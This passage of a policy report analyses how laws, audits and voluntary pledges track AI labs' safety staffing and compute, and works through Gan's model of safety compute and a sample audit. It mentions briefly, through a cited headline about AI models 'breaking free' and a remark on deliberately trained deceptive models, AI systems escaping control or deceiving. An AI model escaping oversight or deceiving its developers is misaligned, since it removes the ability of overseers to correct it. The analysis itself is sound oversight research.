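If the engineer's colleagues cover her tests, the lab has complied with its framework, and nobody outside the lab learns that it lost three days a week of testing. If the lab skips a test it promised in its framework and releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

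A lab could make a resource pledge legally enforceable by including it in its SB 53 framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out. OpenAI made its 20 per cent pledge in an announcement, which the duty to comply with the framework would not have covered. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that sincerely made a promise and later broke it would probably not violate this ban, but it might if it then claimed to be still keeping the promise.

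The law does more to expose a change of terms. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to say whether a funder wanted the change. It can also keep some promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, so the law may not have required the company to explain dropping its pause pledge in February 2026.

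The law mostly doesn't cover limits on use. A report on a new model must list any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, but an exception for one customer, such as the looser policy Anthropic had for the Pentagon, is not generally applicable and probably doesn't need to be listed. Surveillance also fits poorly within the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly used the same thresholds.

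SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore override a duty to publish, depending on how a court interprets "strictly conflicts".

The engineer herself could be the best source of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause for their belief, and losing three days of testing a week might not meet that standard. These protections would have been of limited use to the OpenAI researchers who told journalists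 about their missing compute, because they don't cover reports to the press.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's law both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California in requiring these, which overstates the difference between the two states. It also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

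### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. The assessment of controls could cover staffing. If only two people can run a required test and both spend most of the week on a contract, a careful auditor might report that as a weak control even though the lab has not missed a test yet.

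The auditor would still compare the lab's conduct with its framework, not with an earlier staffing plan. If the framework says only that the lab will test each model before release, moving the engineer isn't a violation. The public might not learn about the move either, since, according to Carahsoft, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report. The full version goes to state officials.

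California and New York give developers more discretion. Both states require a developer to describe how it uses third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But a lab can comply by describing very limited outside testing.

### The EU code's measure on resources

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating the resources in a safety plan. Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter commits a company's management to overseeing the resources the company gives to people responsible for managing systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These resources include staff, money, access to information and compute. An appendix adds that teams testing models should have adequate compute budgets, staffing and engineering support.

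The code requires these resources to be "appropriate" to the risks, but sets no minimum amount or share. Moving the engineer would break the commitment only if it left too few staff for the risks of the lab's models. A lab could reasonably argue that better tools had made up for the loss of her three days. It could also double its other spending while keeping safety spending unchanged, because the code doesn't mention dilution.

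The EU AI Office oversees the code and can ask a company for information under the AI Act, so it could request staffing figures from before and after a contract, which no outside researcher can do. The office would probably keep the figures confidential, since the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply to all five companies. Anthropic's largest possible fine under the Act would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Proving that the resources were inappropriate would be difficult.

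### The White House commitment

The September 2026 White House accord has the fewest public details. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan under which the six signatories will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and give oversight staff enough power to act. Outside auditors will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board will review reports on the internal controls.

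A board committee could find out about the engineer more easily than a state official could, because directors can ask managers for staffing records. But the committee has no stated duty to check how staff divide their time or to publish what it finds. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it.

### Rules that already follow restricted money

US charities have to account for restricted funds separately. Suppose the engineer works for a charity and a foundation's grant pays her whole salary for safety testing. After the contract starts, the charity should charge only two days a week to the grant. If it keeps charging all five, its accounts will be wrong by $300,000 a year, and an auditor could find the error by comparing the charges to the grant with her work records.

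If general support pays an employee's salary, the charity's accounts are correct whichever project she works on. The charity can therefore abandon part of its published safety plan and still keep its promises to donors. Restricted-fund accounting protects the plan only where donors have restricted their gifts to it.

Federal grants have stricter rules on staff time. A university or charity that charges salaries to a grant must keep records of all the paid work those employees actually did, including work the government doesn't fund. An estimate made before the work began isn't enough. The engineer's records would show 40 per cent on safety and 60 per cent on the contract, which the AI laws don't require. Somebody would still have to compare the records with the plan to see that the engineer was meant to spend 100 per cent of the time on safety.

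The Single Audit is a yearly check on organisations that spend at least $1 million in federal awards. It covers state and local governments, universities and other nonprofits, but not companies. The auditor tests a sample of spending on major programmes and might never pick this engineer's file. Some grants require the recipient to maintain its own spending on the same purpose, or forbid it to replace that spending with grant money. Where those terms apply to a major programme, the auditor may have to check compliance with them, which tests directly for substitution. None of the AI laws requires an equivalent check.

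The AI labs' 2025 prototype agreements with the Pentagon are exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, and the Single Audit does not cover companies. A small charity with a $1 million federal research grant may therefore have to keep better records of its safety researchers' time than a lab with an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic has also had to follow the reporting rules for listed companies since November 2026. These are meant to ensure that investors learn of facts that could affect the value of their shares. For example, a company has to disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides at least 10 per cent of the total, though it doesn't have to name the customer. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so this rule would not apply to them.

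The engineer's salary might move from research and development to cost of revenue when she starts working for the customer, but nobody could spot a $300,000 change among Anthropic's billions. Securities law would be more useful if the company published a false figure for safety spending, because investors could sue if the figure mattered to the share price. Like SB 53, the risk of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to publish a figure.

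### Who pays and appoints the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the lab chooses and pays its auditor. Carahsoft notes that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab, and Latham & Watkins adds that the fee can't depend on the result. California's SB 813 similarly lets designated auditors charge "reasonable market rates" but bars them from accepting payment conditional on their findings, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

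These rules prevent a lab from buying a particular verdict, but an auditor may still want to please the lab so that it is hired again. There are only a few large frontier developers, so a specialist firm might depend heavily on each one. A firm with five clients that paid equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Having the state choose the auditor or pay it from a common fund would weaken this incentive, but none of these laws allows either.

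SB 813 requires a designated auditor to report changes in its own funding sources that are relevant to its independence, but it doesn't require the same of labs. Labs also don't have to use a designated auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary. Auditors file their first reports at least 12 months after designation. If the state waited until its January 2028 deadline to set the criteria, no report would be due before 2029.

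AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with California from 2029, and bars them from taking on an audit if a financial or business relationship is likely to affect their judgement. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final law, auditors can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore join a lab soon after giving it a favourable report, unless the broader ban on conflicts of interest applied.

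A government tester wouldn't depend on fees from labs, but the US one has problems with independence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models. In November 2026, two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

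In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry.

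The White House also has a stake in the contracts. The military buys from the same labs that CAISSI tests, and Trump has put Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its use limits, on his new Super Intelligence Force. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding to protect a contract. But a testing centre that answers to the White House would be in an awkward position if it found that Pentagon work was taking staff from a lab's safety tests.

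### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed its agreements with assessors in November, but less seems to be public about Anthropic's terms.

Embedded evaluators are more likely to detect diversion than a state official reading a framework, because someone who works beside a safety team for months would probably notice that an engineer was missing three days a week. But Apollo Research's team at OpenAI will be testing claims about the company's models, and even if it noticed a staffing problem, it might not be free to publish it. The Associated Press notes that the labs can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

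To check for diversion, an embedded evaluator would need the safety team's original staffing and compute plan, its current records, and permission to report a large gap between them without the lab's approval. The access described so far in OpenAI's agreements would be much more useful for judging a model than a budget.

### The case against more disclosure

Military secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. If a lab published how many cleared engineers worked on a classified project, an adversary might guess the project's size and when it would be ready. The Pentagon's 2025 contract papers became public only through a lawsuit. Safety measures can be secret too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were developing secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

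A lab could instead publish the total hours its safety staff spent on all outside contracts. This would protect individual projects if there were many of them, but not if the lab had only one classified customer. SB 53 partly addresses this problem, for the documents it covers, by letting a developer redact information for national security or to protect trade secrets. The developer generally has to describe what it removed and why, and has to keep the original for five years, so investigators could ask for it later even though the public couldn't read it.

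Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing one figure for safety's share than to publishing a full budget. Rivals could use a detailed split between training, research and customers to work out how much a lab was investing in its next model. They would learn less from the safety share alone, particularly if the lab published it a year late. But a figure published that late wouldn't help anyone intervene while the lab was moving staff from safety work to a contract.

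Audits also cost money, and critics doubt that the methods are ready. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Software companies raised concerns about the cost and immaturity of AI auditing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). In Illinois, the trade group NetChoice testified that SB 315 created "an impossible compliance burden" because no recognised standards existed for auditing frontier models, the blog anintent.pages.dev reports.

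NetChoice's objection applies more strongly to audits of whether a model is safe than to audits of how a lab spends its resources. Universities and charities already record staff time for federal grants, and computing clusters keep job logs. Keeping the records would still cost money, and researchers who had to account for every hour would have a little less time for research. A lab could limit both burdens by keeping records only for the teams named in its safety plan.

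Better records might also lead labs to relabel ordinary work as safety work. The engineer's contract could include forecasting the risks of future models, as the Pentagon's agreements do. Her lab could then report all five of her days as safety work, and its published total would not change when she moved to the contract. The label might be fair if the forecasts improved the lab's own tests. An auditor would need to know what she produced during her three days on the contract and whether anyone had run the model tests originally assigned to her.

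## Proposals for minimum safety spending and proof of how compute was used

Several researchers want AI labs to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, which current laws don't require. A minimum would limit how much a contract or an investor's priorities could reduce safety work. But it only works if someone can tell safety work from other work, which is much harder than counting chips.

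### A third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They attached no deadline, auditor or penalty. *Science* published the final version, with 25 authors, in May 2024.

They described a third of the research budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This is true only if about a third of the budget also goes to something else, such as product engineering. If a lab spends its research budget only on safety and capabilities, capabilities get twice as much as safety.

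Many kinds of research would count, including making models more reliable in new situations, understanding how they work internally, reducing bias, and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. A lab that sells security software could probably count some of its product development. Anthropic's 6 per cent estimate for safety is less than a fifth of the target, although the estimate is for compute and the target is for budgets.

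### Minimum shares of compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, published a more detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. US Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, an essay about rapid AI progress, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal would require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70 per cent, to run models for outside customers. They would also have to use a minimum share, for example 25 per cent, "for transparent safety research" or donate it "to external AI safety nonprofits".

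Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check both shares, and the US government would enforce them. The safety minimum would start low, at perhaps 5 per cent, so that little would go wrong if a company spent all of it on capabilities. The group would raise the minimum once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress. The group calls the proposals tentative and says it spent "the better part of a week" on them.

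A required share would prevent dilution because it grows with the lab, whereas OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed amount of compute. It would also stop a large customer contract from using up chips reserved for safety. But the two example minimums leave only 5 per cent for everything else. A lab that agreed to fine-tune a model for the Pentagon might have to fit that work into the 5 per cent, since fine-tuning is different from running an existing model for a customer.

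Giving away compute on this scale would be difficult. A quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about $2.2 billion, roughly 90 times FAR.AI's total revenue for 2024. FAR.AI also limits how much of its revenue can come from AI developers.

AI Futures Project thinks a limit on each company's assessed risk would be better than a compute minimum if regulators could run it well. However, a government could use disputed risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. This would be harder with the same compute minimum for every lab, which matters after the government's attempt to cut off Anthropic.

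The legal basis is uncertain. The group thinks the government could already require labs to slow down, but says some of its proposals may need congressional approval. One reader commenting on the proposal at AI Futures Project argued that no existing statute explicitly covers compute allocation, and that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress can pass emergency laws within days.

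*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes incentives for companies to move resources into either safety research or wider use of existing models. The incentives would apply if AI systems' work on AI research passed a set danger threshold. A lab could therefore respond entirely by expanding use of its existing models, which would slow dangerous research but add nothing to safety research.

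### Gan's model of who should pay

Giving safety research more compute leaves less for a lab's other work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. His model covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. At the start, capability research gets 50 per cent of the lab's compute, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

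The first step is the speed of progress. If $x$ is the share for capability research, $K$ the lab's total compute and $F$ the capability already reached, then capability advances at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}$$

where $\phi(F)$ rises with capability because better models do research faster. Halving $x$ cuts the speed to about 71 per cent. The lab then finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, since its compute keeps growing during the delay.

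The second step is the danger. Safety research builds up knowledge, $S$, which reduces all later risk. The hazard, or risk of catastrophe per month, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the danger of spending time at a given capability level and $k$ is the danger of moving to a higher one. The total hazard over the whole period is $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but also exposes people for longer at each level.

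The third step concerns what customers lose. They lose services immediately if their compute is moved to safety. If the compute comes from capability research instead, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan limits their total loss to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the full amount comes from customers, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent and safety's rises to 14.8 per cent.

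Gan then calculates how much a small increase in safety compute from that point would reduce the hazard. The figures are rates per unit of compute share, and services are measured in the model's own index units.

| Who gives up the compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
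| Capability research, if customers later stay at 45% | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from capability research removes more hazard in both cases. But if customers can use all the chips that capability research releases at the end, each month of delay costs them a lot, so taking the compute from customers is cheaper. The two sources cost the same when customers' share after the 18 months is 63.5 per cent, and customers are the cheaper source only above that share.

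### What the fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on

Gan's main result is that customer-funded safety compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The timing matters, because a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent reduces the probability only to 57.7 per cent. To reach 51 per cent, the lab has to start by devoting more than a third of its compute to safety and lower that share to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability.

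Gan took the 75 per cent assumption from an example by AI Futures Project and did not estimate it from data. When he starts with 25 per cent instead, the result is 14 per cent. The total hazard, $H$, falls by about half in both cases, so the model estimates a proportional reduction under its assumptions.

The results depend most on how productive safety research is assumed to be. AI Futures Project judged that a strong safety regime could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of an initial 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the risk at full speed is 97.9 per cent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent reduces it only to 96.8 per cent.

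Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable AI arrives. If the danger continues at its final rate, declining only as safety knowledge grows, the same 14.5 per cent share leaves the risk at 99.3 per cent. Gan further assumes that a regulator can see and enforce every use of compute, and that rivals don't react.

The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research also depends on whether capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, a separate figure from the 63.5 per cent threshold. Gan concludes that Anthropic's capability research should give up the compute, since at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. Not all of that spending is on research, though, so research's share could be below 64 per cent.

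AI Futures Project's example minimums also reduce capability research's share of compute, but by much more. Compared with Gan's starting shares, capability research would fall from 50 to 5 per cent of compute, while customers' share would rise from 45 to 70 per cent. In Gan's formula, this would delay the finish by about 15 months, more than the 12 months he allows before a rival might overtake the lab. But AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent of compute for capability research. Including this effect shortens the delay to about 10 months, which is within the limit. Whether the policy is feasible in this model therefore depends on how much safety research advances capabilities.

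### Deciding what counts as safety research

AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it less likely to do something its developers forbade, but customers might also pay more for the model. A lab that has to meet a safety minimum has a reason to mention only the safety benefit.

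A lab could raise its reported safety share in several ways without starting any new safety work:

- count the whole cost of training a model as safety because the safety team later tests it
- move security or reliability engineers into a department with "safety" in its name
- count routine monitoring of customer conversations
- put the safety label on any project that has a safety benefit, however small

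How a lab counts compute that serves both safety and other purposes can greatly change the share it reports. If 6 per cent of its research compute is clearly for safety and another 20 per cent serves both purposes, the lab could report anything from 6 to 26 per cent. Reporting both ends of the range and listing the largest mixed projects would be more informative. An auditor could also ask how much compute the lab would have saved by dropping the safety purpose. If the lab would have trained a model anyway, only the compute for the extra safety tests would count.

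Labs may not yet have the records these proposals require. According to Gan, Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for its 6 per cent estimate, and states in its share prospectus that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

AI Futures Project proposes requiring publication instead of asking auditors to judge each project's purpose. The lab would publish the results of all work done on its safety compute. It would also publish the code, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals how its models are built. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The group credits this idea to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

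Requiring labs to publish everything would discourage the worst relabelling, but it would do some harm to the research. A lab might keep its newest models and code out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, so the findings would apply less well to the systems people use. It could also meet the minimum by running huge, pointless experiments, since the rule measures compute used rather than anything learned.

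Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at AI Futures Project, would go further. He told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that AI developers should publish essentially everything about how they train models, while keeping customers' conversations private. Regulators would then have much less need to separate safety from capability research. But AI Futures Project limits its US proposal to safety research, partly because having American companies reveal all their methods would be less desirable without an international deal.

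The alternative is to keep the research private, have auditors estimate how much any capability insights would be worth to the lab, and let the regulator adjust the safety minimum to match. Gan's results suggest that this information would be valuable. He compared fixed rules with what a regulator would choose if it knew how safety research worked. Where customers can use all the released chips, the largest gap between the two was 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Knowing whether safety work also advanced capability eliminated the gap, but knowing whether it was unproductive did not reduce it.

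### What computing records can prove

Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and monitoring chips can help verify rules on large training runs, according to research that Gan cites. Neither method shows why a lab ran a job. Safety tests mostly involve running a model on many questions, which may look a lot like serving users. A researcher who trains a deceptive model to study deception uses the same kinds of computation as a product team.

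| Evidence | What an auditor could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Capacity used at that supplier; whether jobs were training or running models | The purpose of each job; use of other suppliers' chips |
| Chip monitoring | Whether a large training run broke a rule | Whether the run was for safety |
| The lab's job logs | Which team ran each job, and for how long | Whether the team labelled it correctly |
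| Published code and results | What the researchers did and found | Whether they needed that much compute |
| Staff interviews | Why managers moved people or chips | Whether staff felt free to answer honestly |

To calculate the share of compute used for safety, an auditor would need records from every supplier, because leaving out a data centre would make the total too small and the safety share too large. Anthropic buys from at least seven suppliers. Some of them own part of the company, so an auditor shouldn't rely on their word alone.

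AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the labs should be enough for rules within one country. It also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing the underlying data. These proofs could make it harder to fake a log, but they couldn't show whether a project deserved its safety label.

A second reader of the proposal warned that a lab could restrict auditors' access once their findings became expensive. GovAI, a research organisation, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that its researchers have developed frameworks for outside reviews of whether labs follow their safety frameworks. Such reviews could also cover staff and compute if a lab put figures for them in its safety framework.

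### Changing the terms of the funding

A forum post, *We Don’t Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, suggests that a third party hold safety grants in escrow until a lab proves how it used its compute. The proof would rely on a unique identity for each lab's hardware and on power measurements, and payment would stop automatically if the records didn't match.

A reply to the post objected that philanthropic money mostly goes to universities, nonprofits and small research teams, while frontier labs pay for safety from revenue. Withholding grants would therefore do little to control the largest labs, and it could hurt small ones. If a faulty sensor stopped a grant to a nonprofit with a few months of reserves, researchers might lose their salaries even though they had done the work.

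Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something once someone develops it. The funder pays for a result, so it doesn't have to track every chip. But this doesn't prevent substitution, because a lab could win a prize for research it had already planned and spend the money on capabilities.

Staff could report the diversion of safety resources if the law protected them. Bengio and colleagues call for whistleblower protections in general. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, along with legal protection and harsh penalties, might be enough to check labs' compute shares. Legal protection would help with diversion only if staff could report a broken resource commitment without having to show that it created a catastrophic danger.

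AI Futures Project also suggests that companies publish their compute allocation or share it with outside assessors. A public register of funding terms would complement this by listing each funder, the amount, the purpose and any conditions. Outsiders could then check whether a lab had changed its safety plan soon after accepting a condition, although military secrecy would still leave gaps in what they could see.

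A separate safety account would make it harder to quietly move safety money to other uses. A group of chips that only the safety team could schedule would do the same for compute. Managers could still put less into the account the following year, so it would protect the current year's budget better than it would protect a long-term promise.

Board approval would be most useful for conditions that affect the plan itself. Dario Amodei reportedly did not find the provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI's mergers until the deal was closing. Requiring a full board vote on every such condition would force managers to reveal it earlier. The directors might still accept it, particularly if the lab badly needed the money.

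### A sample report

Suppose a lab plans its year using Gan's starting shares, with 1,000 units of compute and 40 full-time safety staff who cost $500,000 each. At the end of the year, it reports that safety has grown. The last column excludes 30 units of compute used for customer monitoring and nine people working on a defence contract, which the original plan did not count as safety.

| | Planned | Reported | Using the plan's definition |
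|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research compute | 500 | 560 | 560 |
| Safety compute | 50 | 78 | 48 |
| Customer compute | 450 | 662 | 692 |
| Total compute | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Safety's share of compute | 5% | 6% | 3.7% |
| Safety staff | 40 | 44 | 35 |
| Cost of safety staff | $20m | $22m | $17.5m |

The report would also list the earmarked income:

| Source | Received this year | Condition |
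|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $5m | Only for salaries of staff who test models |
| Defence department | $2m, under a contract ceiling of $40m | Nine cleared staff must forecast risks from future models |
| Cloud company | $500m investment | Payable when the lab reaches 1,300 units of compute |

An auditor would first ask who decided to count monitoring as safety, and when. If the lab made the change after learning that it would miss its 5 per cent target, that looks much worse than if it had announced the new definition before the year began. The auditor would also ask whether the monitoring was new. If the lab had already been doing it, none of the rise from 5 to 6 per cent came from additional monitoring.

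The lab planned to spend $20 million of its own money on salaries but spent $15 million, plus $5 million from the foundation and $2 million from the defence department. The fall in its own spending equals the foundation's grant, which suggests that the grant replaced the lab's money and the defence funding added to the total. The auditor would check this against the budget that managers approved before they knew about the grant.

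The nine people on the defence contract cost $4.5 million, but the department paid only $2 million. The lab covered the other $2.5 million, and spending on the planned safety work fell short by the same amount, which looks like diversion. The auditor would ask whether anyone else had run the tests those nine people had been due to run.

Keeping safety at 5 per cent would have taken 65 units, but the lab used 48. Of the 17 missing units, 15 are dilution and the other 2 are a cut from the planned amount. Because of the cloud company's condition, the auditor would ask whether managers had bought chips faster to earn the $500 million, and whether they had considered giving safety its share of the new chips.

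Even the 48 units might be too high. The auditor could draw 200 jobs from the safety logs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and ask an independent researcher to review them. If 30 turned out to be mainly product work, about 15 per cent of the safety compute would be mislabelled, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. The lab's real figure would then be between about 38 and 43 units, or around 3 per cent of its compute, which is half of what it reported.
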